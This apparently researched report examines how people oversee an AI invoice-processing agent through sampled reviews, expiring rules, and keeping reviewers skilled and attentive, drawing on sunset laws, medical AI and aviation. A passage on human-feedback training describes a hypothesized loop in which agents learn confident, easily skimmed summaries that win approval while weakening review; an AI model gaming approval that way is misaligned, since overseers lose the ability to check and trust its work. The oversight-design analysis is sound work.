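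Doctronic's pilot for renewing prescriptions follows the same pattern. Physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy receives them, the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and then 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement doesn't specify how to choose that 5–10%, so Doctronic could in principle pick the simplest cases. Requiring a random sample would add almost no work. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI generally agreed with physicians during the first five months, but the sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic. Utah has started its own independent review.

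The consumer group Public Citizen objects to this kind of design, warning in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". This does leave individual patients less protected. Under a 10% sample, nine out of ten patients without a side effect or an escalation get no physician review, and the tenth may have used the treatment before the review happens. But a regular random sample can still reveal that the AI has begun to make more mistakes, which protects later patients. That trade-off is easier to defend for acne cream than for a drug that can do lasting harm in a week.

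### Rules that a sample seldom reaches

At the invoice company, 300 invoices a month is a 3% sample. A common rule that settles 900 invoices a month gets about 27 checks a month, so a serious fault will soon show up. A rule that settles one invoice a month gets a check about once every 33 months on average. The chance that such a rule goes three years without a check is 0.97³⁶, or about 33%, so out of 1,000 such rules, about 330 would have no check in that time.

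The sample still helps the company estimate how many of the rare rules are wrong. If 50 are wrong, about 5% of the rare invoices in the sample will be bad, and the company will have a fair estimate within a year or so. But even if its reviewers catch every error, it will have found only about 15 of the 50 wrong rules by then, and the other 35 will go on settling invoices wrongly.

The stratified sample of 150 rare invoices a month does better, checking each rare rule about every seven months on average, although about 140 of the 1,000 rules would still go a whole year without a check. To check every rare rule within a year, the company could go through them in turn, checking the latest invoice under 84 of them each month. Expiry dates would have a similar effect.

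One invoice a year gives little evidence about a rule like the one for machine repairs, where a single error costs $20,000. Reviewing all twelve of its invoices each year, before payment, would take less time than one day's escalations took in the first month.

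## Giving rules an expiry date

An expiry date brings every rule still in use back to a reviewer, including rarely used rules that a random sample could miss for years. Legislators call such a provision a *sunset clause*.

Suppose the invoice company sets its freight rule to expire after twelve months. The agent then sends the next freight charge to a reviewer, as if no rule covered it. The reviewer decides the invoice and then renews the rule, changes it or leaves it expired. If no freight charge arrives again, the rule stays expired and nobody has to spend time on it. Without expiry dates, old decisions tend to stay. About 87% of the exclusions in the SigmaHQ collection were still in force after three years.

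### Dates, uses and events

A fixed date is the simplest option, and it works even when nobody has noticed a change. A limit on the number of uses brings frequently used rules back for review sooner. With a limit of 500 invoices, a rule for a common type of invoice would expire after about 17 days, but a rule for a rare type would last more than 40 years. A use limit therefore needs a date as well.

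A rule can also be set to expire upon an event, such as the arrival of a new law, contract or AI model. The courier rule would then have expired on the day the new tax law took effect, provided someone had linked the rule to tax law. But if every new model ended all thousand rules, the company would be back to the 642 escalations of its first month. Only rules that correct a particular model's mistakes need to expire when that model is replaced.

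The design by Bindschaedler and colleagues combines several of these limits. An approval normally covers a single action. It can be reused only under the same version of the policy, so a policy change sends cases back to a person. Reuse also requires evidence that the original reviewer still has authority, such as a time-limited credential or a fresh check that nobody has revoked that authority.

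### What happens on the expiry date

For most rules that release payments, the company can escalate the next case after the rule expires, which causes one short delay. But about 40 courier invoices arrive each working day, so a queue would soon build up behind the first. For common types of invoice, a reviewer should decide one shortly before the expiry date. Where a single error could be very expensive, as with a rule that accepts new bank details, the agent can suspend the action until the rule's owner has dealt with it.

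Rules that *block* payments, such as the hold on suppliers under investigation, should stay in force after their expiry date, and the owner should get a reminder.

Renewing rules automatically unless someone objects defeats the purpose of an expiry date. Nobody would object to the courier rule, because nobody has a reason to look at it, and the agent would keep paying the wrong amount for another year. The log would show a recent renewal date for every rule, so a manager looking for old rules would find none. The US Congressional Research Service says that "discretionary sunset review" might be an oxymoron, since a sunset clause is supposed to force someone to act.

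Bindschaedler and colleagues prevent a similar problem with reused decisions by not letting one reuse serve as the basis for another. The invoice company could likewise start a rule's expiry period from the last time a person decided a case of that type.

### About 80 re-approvals a month

Expiry dates stop the escalation rate from falling to zero. Let L be the life of a rule in months and λ the number of matching cases that arrive each month. After the rule expires, the next matching case takes 1/λ months to arrive on average, so a reviewer renews the rule about once every L + 1/λ months. Adding over all rules gives the average number of re-approvals a month:

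Σ 1/(L + 1/λᵢ)

If rules expire after twelve months, the ten common rules need 10/12, or about 0.8, re-approvals a month. Each of the thousand rare rules comes up for re-approval about every thirteen months, because its next invoice arrives about a month after the rule expires. Together the rare rules need 1,000/13, or about 77, re-approvals a month. The total is about 78 a month, and the escalation rate settles near 0.8%, compared with 0.04% in the sixth month without expiry dates. If each re-approval takes half an hour, the work takes one person about a week every month.

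The manager can now also compare the escalation rate with the 0.8% figure. If the rate drops well below that while the mix of invoices stays the same, some expired rules are probably not reaching a reviewer.

The total depends heavily on when the rules expire. Suppose the company introduces expiry dates after it already has its thousand rules. It could let them all expire on the same day or spread the first dates evenly over a year:

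| Month after the first expiry date | Re-approvals if all rules expire on one day | Re-approvals if dates are spread over a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 642 | 32 |
| 2 | 233 | 65 |
| 3 | 86 | 77 |
| 4 | 31 | 82 |
| 5 | 12 | 83 |
| 6 | 4 | 84 |

The middle column repeats the company's first six months, because every type of invoice is treated as new again. Having each rule expire twelve months after its own approval would only partly help, since reviewers approved most of the rules within a few weeks. Re-approvals would still reach about 330 in the fourteenth month.

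Australia faced this problem because its regulations expire after ten years and the government had registered many old ones in bulk when it opened a public register in 2005. The Parliament of Australia's *Legislative Instruments Amendment (Sunsetting Measures) Bill 2012* (2012) gave them staged expiry dates. In Texas, state agencies usually get twelve more years after a review, but doc.surf's *Sunset Advisory Commission* notes that the legislature may shorten this to even out the workload.

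Some rules, though, should expire together. *Legislation Amendment (Sunsetting Review and Other Measures) Bill 2018* (Ramesh, 2018) explains that Australia's Attorney-General can align the expiry dates of related regulations so that an agency reviews them as a group. At the invoice company, the rule that accepted new bank details and the rule that paid small invoices were dangerous only in combination. If both expired on the same day, one reviewer could consider them together.

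### Shorter lives for riskier rules

Giving every rule the same lifetime is easy to explain, but it treats rules on office paper the same as rules on courier payments. If a change is equally likely at any time, it will on average come halfway through a rule's life. The agent would then underwithhold tax on couriers, at $36,000 a month, for about six months if the rule lasts twelve months, or about six weeks if it lasts three.

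A company can estimate a sensible life by balancing this loss against the cost of re-approval. Let r be the cost of one re-approval, h the chance that the rule becomes outdated in a given month, and ℓ the monthly loss once it has. When hL is small, the average monthly cost is about

r/L + hℓL/2

which is lowest when

L = √(2r/(hℓ))

If a re-approval costs $20 and h is 1%, the best life is about ten days for the courier rule and fourteen months for the office paper rule, which can lose only $20 a month. Because of the square root, a rule that can lose a hundred times as much needs re-approval only ten times as often.

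The formula assumes that reviewers always recognise an outdated rule, which is optimistic when they see the same one every ten days. A one-month expiry may be more realistic for the common types. Applying it to all ten would raise the number of re-approvals from 78 to 87 a month, which is little extra work for checking the rules that settle 90% of the invoices.

### How expiry has worked elsewhere

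Colorado passed the first state sunset law in the United States in 1976. Texas followed a year later, and its results are among the best documented. Under the Texas law, an agency ceases to exist on its expiry date unless the legislature votes to continue it, according to SNAC's *Texas. Sunset Advisory Commission*.

The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. Texas abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, and abolished another 54 while merging them or transferring their work. Even if each of these came from a separate review, about five reviews in six left the agency or programme in place. But those that survived were often changed. Since 2001, 80% of the commission's recommendations to the legislature have become law. A review in 2018–19 found that Texas still regulated alcohol under laws largely unchanged since 1935, and the state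 then cut the number of licences and permits from 75 to 36.

In 2025, the legislature ended the Texas Lottery Commission by not passing the bill that would have continued it, but another agency took over the lottery. Counts of abolished agencies can therefore overstate how much government activity stopped.

Results across the other states were mixed. Daniels, in *Termination, Innovation and the American States*, reports that 36 states adopted sunset laws and ended 271 boards and agencies within six years of the first law. By January 1989 the total was 325, so most of the terminations came early. The first reviews may have removed obviously useless bodies, or legislatures may have lost interest. Florida ended 90 agencies but created 104 new ones. Twelve states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws, and most of these had legislatures with little capacity for detailed reviews.

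Occupational licences proved especially hard to end. Thornton and Timmons (2015), in *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*, found only eight cases in 40 years where a state stopped requiring a licence, and court rulings caused two of them. Sunset reviews usually recommended keeping the licence, and when they didn't, legislatures usually kept it anyway. Hawaii's auditor recommended deregulating barbers and beauty workers at least three times, without success. Texas has since done more, eliminating 68 types of licences, registrations and permits over two legislative sessions, according to the commission.

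Australia's system ended a larger share of what came up for review. Argument's *Is 'Sunsetting' Limping Off into the Sunset?* quotes an official 2017 count of 2,024 regulations and similar instruments that had appeared on expiry lists. Agencies let 413 lapse (20%), repealed 340 (17%) and replaced 462 (23%). The count doesn't break down the other 40%, some of which were probably not yet due. These figures don't show how many instruments were harmful or even still in use. Climate Control News' *Amendments to cut red tape and spinsters* reported in 2013 that the government planned to repeal more than 12,000 regulations that year, including those for a handgun buyback that had finished in 2004.

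Computer security offers a closer parallel to the invoice company. A firewall's settings determine which network traffic it lets through. PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, requires companies to review these settings at least every six months, according to WithPCI's *1.2.7 Configurations of NSCs are reviewed at least once every six months*. Assessors also check that the company has removed or updated settings with no current business justification, according to The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 1.2.7*. Requirement A3.4.1, which WithPCI also reproduces, sets the same interval for reviewing people's access rights.

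These requirements make companies review their rules but don't make the rules expire. If nobody reviews a firewall rule, the company may fail its assessment, but the rule keeps letting traffic through. A time-limited credential, such as an access key that stops working after a day, fails safely even if everyone forgets about it. There seem to be no public counts of how many firewall rules or access rights these reviews remove, so the standard is better evidence that regular review is feasible than that it works.

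### Keeping renewal from becoming a formality

People can renew a rule without reconsidering it. In March 2017, an Australian minister remade a maritime safety code of more than 200 pages, with its content unchanged, just over a week before it would have expired. Argument criticises this as a quick fix, although the new version was to last only two years while a working group finished its review. Under the payment-card standard, according to SECURITM's copy of the guidance, a separate quarterly check confirms that firewall reviews have taken place but does not repeat them, so a company could pass it with careless reviews.

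One remedy is to have the reviewer decide the next invoice before learning that a rule has expired, as in a sampled review. Software then shows what the old rule would have done. If the two decisions differ, the rule stays off until its owner finds out why. If they match, the reviewer still has to check that the rule isn't too broad, since a match on one $85 freight charge is weak evidence that the rule is right for charges of $145.

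The reviewer should also write down a reason for renewal that refers to something they checked, such as "Contract renewed in May, freight clause unchanged." That reason shows that someone opened the contract, and an auditor can verify it, whereas "Still needed" would fit any rule.

A daily limit on renewals would protect reviewers from a backlog. Seventy-eight renewals a month is fewer than four each working day, so a limit of ten per reviewer would leave room to catch up after a holiday. Invoices beyond the limit should wait until the next day. If all the rules expired at once, a single reviewer would face about thirty a day and would be tempted to approve them without checking.

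These remedies address known ways that renewals fail, but they are untested for AI agents' rules. The company can check its own records for signs that renewals are failing. If 1% of rules become outdated each month, about one in nine will be outdated after a year, so reviewers should be changing or withdrawing about nine of the 78 rules they see each month. The 1% is a guess, but if reviewers renew every rule unchanged for several months, the company has good reason to examine some of those renewals.

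Another objection is that sound rules may lapse by accident. For this reason, the law firm Maddocks warned Australian agencies in 2017 to start reviews well before the expiry date. The risk is real for laws, because people may depend on a regulation that no longer exists. At the invoice company, the agent sends the next invoice to a reviewer, so an accidental lapse usually means only a late payment. This is a strong reason to escalate cases when a rule expires instead of rejecting them.

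Lobbying can also decide what survives a review. *Agency Heads' Assessments of Sunset Review in Texas, USA*, based on a survey, suggests that agencies with more influence and more support from the people they serve resist change more easily. The Texas Comptroller reports about 2,500 public comments on proposals to deregulate or transfer several health-related licensing programmes. But lobbying does not always succeed. According to a document in the records of the Alaska State Legislature, Florida stopped regulating trucking in 1980 after an especially intensive review, despite vigorous opposition from the Florida Trucking Association.

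Interest groups can also use renewal to get something new. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which campaigns for smaller government, complains that these groups add their own provisions to bills the legislature has to pass to keep an agency open. In an accounts department, someone might raise the freight ceiling from $150 to $250 while renewing the rule. The company should treat any change that widens a rule as a new rule, which needs a second approval. A manager whose targets depend on fast payment should not decide on renewals alone.

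The work of reviewing rules creates pressure to exempt the largest sets of them. In 2016, Australia exempted its entire Migration Regulations, which affect millions of visa holders. The minister argued that remaking them would be costly and that regular amendments already kept them up to date. The counterargument is that if they were up to date, reviewing and remaking them shouldn't take much work. The same reply would apply to an accounts manager who wanted to exempt the ten most common rules because they were too important to interrupt.

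Reviews also have to be worth their cost. South Carolina ended its sunset programme in 1998 because reviews cost far more than they saved, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006). By its own estimate, the Texas commission returns $17 for every dollar of its funding. For the invoice company, cost is a reason to give low-risk rules later expiry dates, so that reviewers have time for the others.

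### Retiring an old rule for each new one

Some schemes limit the number of rules by requiring people to remove one when they add one. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs and 827 automatic checks. After a week with five incidents, Wu adopted a "Sunset Law" of trying to retire an equivalent mechanism before adding a new one. Each new safeguard can interact badly with existing parts. A tool Wu had built to correct differences between the system's intended and actual settings caused three incidents of its own.

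In the five weeks after adopting this law, Wu removed more duplicate components than new checks were added, and incidents became less frequent. Wu cautions that other changes may explain the drop.

A follow-up paper, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), describes how the law applied to a new program that checks the assistant's messages for made-up content. Whoever added new machinery had to name what it would retire. This program retired the part of a weekly inspection in which a person looked for known faults, which left that person more time to look for unfamiliar ones.

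Despite its name, the Sunset Law sets no expiry dates. It prompts a review only when someone adds something, and it does not require the review to cover the oldest or riskiest parts. By the sixth month, the invoice company is adding about four rules a month. If it withdrew one old rule for each new one, it would take more than 20 years to withdraw a thousand.

Two faulty checks in Wu's own system show what such a law can miss. A weekly health check reported success for three months while testing a backup AI model instead of the main one. Another check rejected a correct report because its formula no longer fit the report's format, which had changed four months earlier. With a monthly expiry date, a person would have reviewed both checks several times in those months, but would still have had to ask what each one was measuring.

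## Keeping reviewers skilled when they see few cases

Sampled reviews and expiry dates work only if reviewers can still recognise a bad invoice. At the invoice company, escalations fell from 642 in the first month to four in the sixth, so escalations alone give reviewers little practice.

New staff have a different problem, because they may get no simple cases to learn on. Someone who joined in the first month started with simple invoices before moving on to harder ones. By the seventh month, rules settle the simple ones. If the agent escalates whatever it finds unclear, a newcomer's first case may be a disputed bill under a contract with three amendments. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who use AI agents for a task may never develop the basic skills needed to become experts in it.

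Reviewers get more practice if the company samples 300 invoices a month and re-approves 78 expired rules, which adds up to about 380 decisions. But most of the sampled invoices are common types and nearly all are correct, so reviewers mainly practise approving good invoices.

Reviewers' weaker judgement can also affect the agent. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and often evaluate deployed agents by signals such as how often users disapprove. Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential loop in which a tired or disengaged reviewer approves a plan because the explanation sounds fluent. If the developer treats that approval as a success, training rewards confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Such summaries and plans make careful review harder, so later approvals are even less reliable. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever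 users approve things that aren't correct.

Mitchell and colleagues did not measure the loop, which occurs only if a developer trains on users' approvals. The invoice company has a shorter version without training, because its reviewers' approvals become the agent's rules. Mitchell and colleagues recommend auditing approvals against an independent measure of review quality before training on them. The company could use its sampled reviews the same way, by checking whether recently approved rules have more errors than older ones.

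### Doctors who used AI to find growths

The closest evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish clinics that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. After that, the examination date determined whether the software was on.

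The study compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of about 28 years of experience.

The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the patients differed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result, but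 other differences may remain. Detection rates also fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, as they would if those high rates had been partly luck. The doctors also knew when the software was off.

Even if the software caused the fall, lost skill may not be the reason. The doctors did only about a fifth fewer unaided examinations than before, and skill built up over decades seems unlikely to disappear in three months. More practice might not fix the problem if, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest, people who come to rely on an aid become less motivated and less focused without it.

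Later studies are more reassuring. In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after its removal. They counted the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
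| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group had become significantly better or worse by the end, after adjustment for differences between patients. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may not have relied on it much. Their result doesn't rule out a decline, because its 95% interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

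Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied one Japanese centre for three years, where half of the examination rooms had detection software. Among 4,712 matched patients, adenoma detection without the software did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates improved. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the software.

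A letter about the same study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors without the software found larger adenomas more often than doctors using it, and invasive cancer more than twice as often. It suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths, in which case the harm comes from using the software rather than from losing skill.

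There is therefore still no sound evidence of a lasting loss of skill. Sánchez (2026) classes the Polish finding as a "signal" in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis. A signal is a result from a single study or from a design open to other explanations. The software also has benefits to weigh against any loss. In *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, the American Gastroenterological Association describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, in which detection rates rose by 4 percentage points at US veterans' hospitals that adopted such tools.

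### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Airline pilots have long worked with automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display.

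*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016) suggests that manual control depends on practice too. In the study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand in a simulator. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total flight experience or the time since flight school. Practice may not be the cause, because pilots who fly more may differ in other ways. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an accounts reviewer with twenty years' experience will stay good at the work without doing any. Most of that work is also closer to the mental tasks that gave Casner's pilots trouble than to manual control.

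People may not notice their skills declining. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a test in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but their flying fell below the standard for a US airline transport licence on all five. Asking reviewers whether they feel out of practice therefore can't replace testing them.

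### Testing reviewers without their software

Suppose the invoice company's reviewers use software that compares each invoice with the supplier's contract and highlights anything that doesn't match. If the software breaks down or can't read a new contract format, the reviewers have to find missing discounts themselves. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, define *verification capacity* as the ability to detect a specified error without the automated check that people normally rely on.

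To measure it, the company can give reviewers unfamiliar invoices with known answers and switch off the highlighting. The *hit rate* is the share of bad invoices they reject, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of good invoices they reject. The hit rate alone would be misleading, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every bad invoice. The *sensitivity index*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two:

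d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, 1.645 for 95% and −1.645 for 5%. Reviewers who reject half of the bad invoices and 5% of the good ones therefore score 0 + 1.645 = 1.645. Reviewers who reject 79% of the bad invoices and 20% of the good ones are more inclined to reject but about equally skilled, since they score 0.81 + 0.84 = 1.65.

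Gan and Gan measure skill by the square of d′, because the squares add when sources of evidence are independent. In their example, people without training for the task have a d′ of 0.5, while trained reviewers have a d′ of 1.645 alone and 2.993 with the software. The squares are 0.25, 2.71 and 8.96. Training therefore adds 2.71 − 0.25 = 2.46, and the software adds 8.96 − 2.71 = 6.25.

The company should also score the software alone on the same invoices. If its squared score is 9 but it adds only 6.25 to the reviewers' result, the reviewers may be ignoring some of its findings, relying on it too much, or already noticing the same errors themselves. If its score is lower on recent invoices, the software is becoming less accurate, even if nobody has reported a fault.

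The test has to be fairly large. With 100 bad and 100 good invoices, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25 in this example. The 95% range then corresponds to catching 31% to 69% of bad invoices at a 5% false-alarm rate. Adding 300 good invoices reduces the standard error to 0.16. A single test can show that reviewers are far below a target, but it can't show that their skill has declined slightly since last month. The company could combine several reviewers' results or compare tests a year apart.

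Each test should contain invoices of similar difficulty. Everyday results are a poor substitute because, as *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out, people tend to get more AI support on harder cases. They may do worse on those cases because of the difficulty, not the support.

### How a better checker can lead to weaker reviewers

Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to show why an organisation might let its reviewers' skill decline even if it understands the risk. The organisation pays for practice and training and bears the full cost of missed errors. If K is its present skill, q the share that survives each period, and u the skill gained from practice and training, its skill in the next period is

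qK + u

While the automated checker works, both it and the reviewers provide evidence about errors. When the checker improves, a small increase in the reviewers' skill prevents fewer mistakes than before but costs just as much, so the organisation invests less in skill.

Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. Each goes through a long period in which the checker works, and then loses it:

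| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker catches nearly everything until the checker fails. Its staff then catch 21.5% of errors, not much more than the 12.6% that people untrained for the task would catch. They improve once the organisation starts training again, but many errors get through in the meantime.

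These results come from a model, and Gan and Gan chose its numbers for illustration. They assume that staff lose 15% of their skill each period and that the checker is out of action a fifth of the time, in interruptions averaging about eight periods. They also assume that the organisation notices each failure at once and that errors are no more common during interruptions than at other times.

The model also assumes that human skill and the checker can partly replace each other. Under its formulas, this holds whenever the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3%, and at lower rates if the checker can catch at least half of the errors without skilled reviewers. It may not hold for a tool that makes expertise more useful, such as one that finds the relevant contract clause but leaves the reviewer to interpret it.

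Cutting practice isn't necessarily a mistake. Over the long run, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. The first does worse only during interruptions, when it misses 41.3% and the other misses 23.0%. Keeping enough skill to catch at least half of all errors at any time would raise the first organisation's total cost by about 15%.

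An organisation can also change how it works during an interruption. If the staff with the least practice accepted a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, they would catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%, though they would hold up one good case in five. The invoice company could delay many payments until the software is working again, but a hospital can't always wait.

### Enough skill to last until help arrives

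Training that starts after the checker fails takes time to help. Suppose the reviewers need a skill level of 1, lose 10% of their skill each period, and get no benefit from new training until four periods after the failure. They then have to cope with the first four periods using the skill they already have:

| Periods since the failure | Skill if they start at 1 | Skill if they start at 1.372 |
| --- | --- | --- |
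| 0 | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 1.000 |

Reviewers who have just enough skill when the checker fails fall short one period later. To still have 1 after three periods of loss, they must start with

1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

In general, if the required skill is K\* and new training takes L periods to help, the starting level must be at least K\*/q^(L−1).

The same calculation works with test scores. In the earlier example, catching half of the bad invoices at a false-alarm rate of 5% required a skill of 2.46. Multiplying by 1.372 gives 3.37, and adding the 0.25 that untrained people have gives a squared d′ of 3.62. At the same false-alarm rate, the invoice company's reviewers would therefore have to catch about 60% of bad invoices on the day the software fails to still catch 50% three periods later.

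Training already under way lowers the starting skill reviewers need. If a course will add 0.2 to their skill two periods after the failure, they need to start at about 1.125 instead of 1.372. The calculation assumes that reviewers regain no skill by working without the software. In an accounts department they probably would regain some, so the true requirement may be lower.

### Practice minimums and other remedies

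Some professions already require a minimum amount of practice. As Gan and Gan describe, a US nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep an active licence. Each year, operators also take a test and practise rare emergencies, in a simulator where necessary. A US airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

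Such minimums are easy to check but may cover the wrong skills. Three landings give pilots little practice at navigating without a map display, and deciding twenty invoices a month without software would achieve little if all twenty were courier bills. The invoice company could require each reviewer to decide ten invoices of rare types from the monthly sample. Gan and Gan recommend basing the minimum on how many errors reviewers need to catch, not on hours worked.

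The company also has to record whether reviewers do the practice. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because manual handling errors had increased. Three years later, a government auditor found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots kept up these skills and was not well equipped to find out how often they flew by hand.

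People may avoid practice if they fear the consequences of having it recorded. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that some pilots avoid flying by hand because they don't want to trigger alerts in the airline's flight data monitoring. The invoice company should therefore keep mistakes made in practice out of performance reviews.

Simulation is useful for practising on errors that are rare in ordinary work. Reviewers could spend an afternoon looking for past and invented frauds, and learn immediately which they missed. Gan and Gan cite a review of medical training in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. But simulated cases include only the problems somebody thought of. Most pilots in a survey that Halldale describes also considered simulator training insufficient without practice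 on real flights.

Rotation gives reviewers real cases to practice on. Long-haul pilots make few landings, so Haslbeck and Hörmann suggest switching them to short-haul flights more often. An accounts reviewer could spend a few weeks a year in the purchasing department, working with the contracts behind the invoices.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between working with and without AI. The Polish doctors did this. After the software arrived, they did nearly half of their examinations without it, yet their unaided detection rate still fell. If the software was the cause, alternating from day to day isn't enough. Longer periods without it might work better, but no study here compared the two.

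A company can also build practice into everyday work by having people reach their own decision before they see the software's. In a writing experiment, *Borrowed or kept?*, participants told to adopt AI output reasoned worse without it twenty minutes later than people who had never used it, but participants who first had to commit to their own position did not. The experiment covered only one session, so the long-term effect is unknown. But the invoice company's reviewers already decide first in sampled reviews, and they could do the same for escalated invoices with little extra effort.

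Newcomers could also learn from the monthly sample by deciding simple invoices, then comparing their answers with an experienced reviewer's. Some AI help need not hinder their learning, as long as they still do the work. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, surgical trainees stitched wounds while software showed them the path an expert would take. They did better than other trainees in tests without the guidance.

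The company could require reviewers who have been away or have fallen below the minimum to work under supervision when they return. Reactor operators who miss their minimum must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before resuming their duties. At the invoice company, a colleague could check the returning reviewer's first twenty decisions before any payment goes out.

A reviewer returning under supervision needs a colleague who is still in practice, which is a problem when everyone's caseload shrinks at once. If the company has ten reviewers and 78 re-approvals a month, each reviewer gets about eight. Assigning all 78 to two reviewers would give them 39 each and keep both in better practice. But if one left, the company would lose half of its practised reviewers, so a third should handle enough cases to be able to step in.

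## Keeping reviewers attentive when errors are rare

Reviewers expect errors in a skills test where half the invoices are bad, but they learn not to expect them in ordinary review, where a monthly sample of 300 invoices may contain a handful of bad ones or none. Reviewers who do well on the test may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors in the monthly sample, even though they know the contracts just as well.

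People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search simulated baggage images. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The paper also reports that later studies found the effect with letters, road hazards and mammograms.

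### A higher threshold for saying "error"

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people miss rare targets mainly because they want stronger evidence before they say "yes". The threshold for saying "yes" rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations when targets were rare, while the ability to tell targets from everything else hardly changed. The true shift is probably smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

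A higher threshold can hide a lot of skill. Reviewers with the d′ of 1.645 from the earlier skills test could perform at any of these levels:

| Good invoices they question | Bad invoices they catch |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 79% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 1% | 25% |

Some of this caution makes sense. Let p be the share of invoices that are bad, c_f the cost of questioning a good invoice and c_m the cost of missing a bad one. To keep total costs low, a reviewer should question an invoice when the evidence is at least this many times as likely to come from a bad invoice as from a good one:

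(1 − p)/p × c_f/c_m

If the two costs are equal, the threshold is 1 when half of the invoices are bad and 49 when 2% are. But if 2% are bad and a miss costs 49 times as much as a needless question, the threshold falls back to 1. Misses are very expensive in a sampled review, because one missing discount in Company B's sample leads to 197 others that month. A reviewer who thinks only about the $50 on a single invoice will set the threshold too high.

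Reviewers can also stop looking too soon. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked the eyes of 32 students who searched for rare letters among similar ones. The students missed 32% of the targets, and had never looked directly at more than half of the ones they missed. An invoice reviewer makes the same mistake by approving a payment without opening the contract. Sometimes people get used to answering "no" and answer too quickly, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes. A button that undoes the last approval could help with those slips.

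### Whether experts miss less

The best field evidence comes from breast screening. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes how researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to an urban hospital's normal workload over nine months. The hospital's readers missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half showed cancer. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe suggests from this work that about half of the cancers missed in screening may be missed because cancer is rare among the cases. That estimate is rough because the later session also differed from clinical work in other ways, such as having no effect on patients' care.

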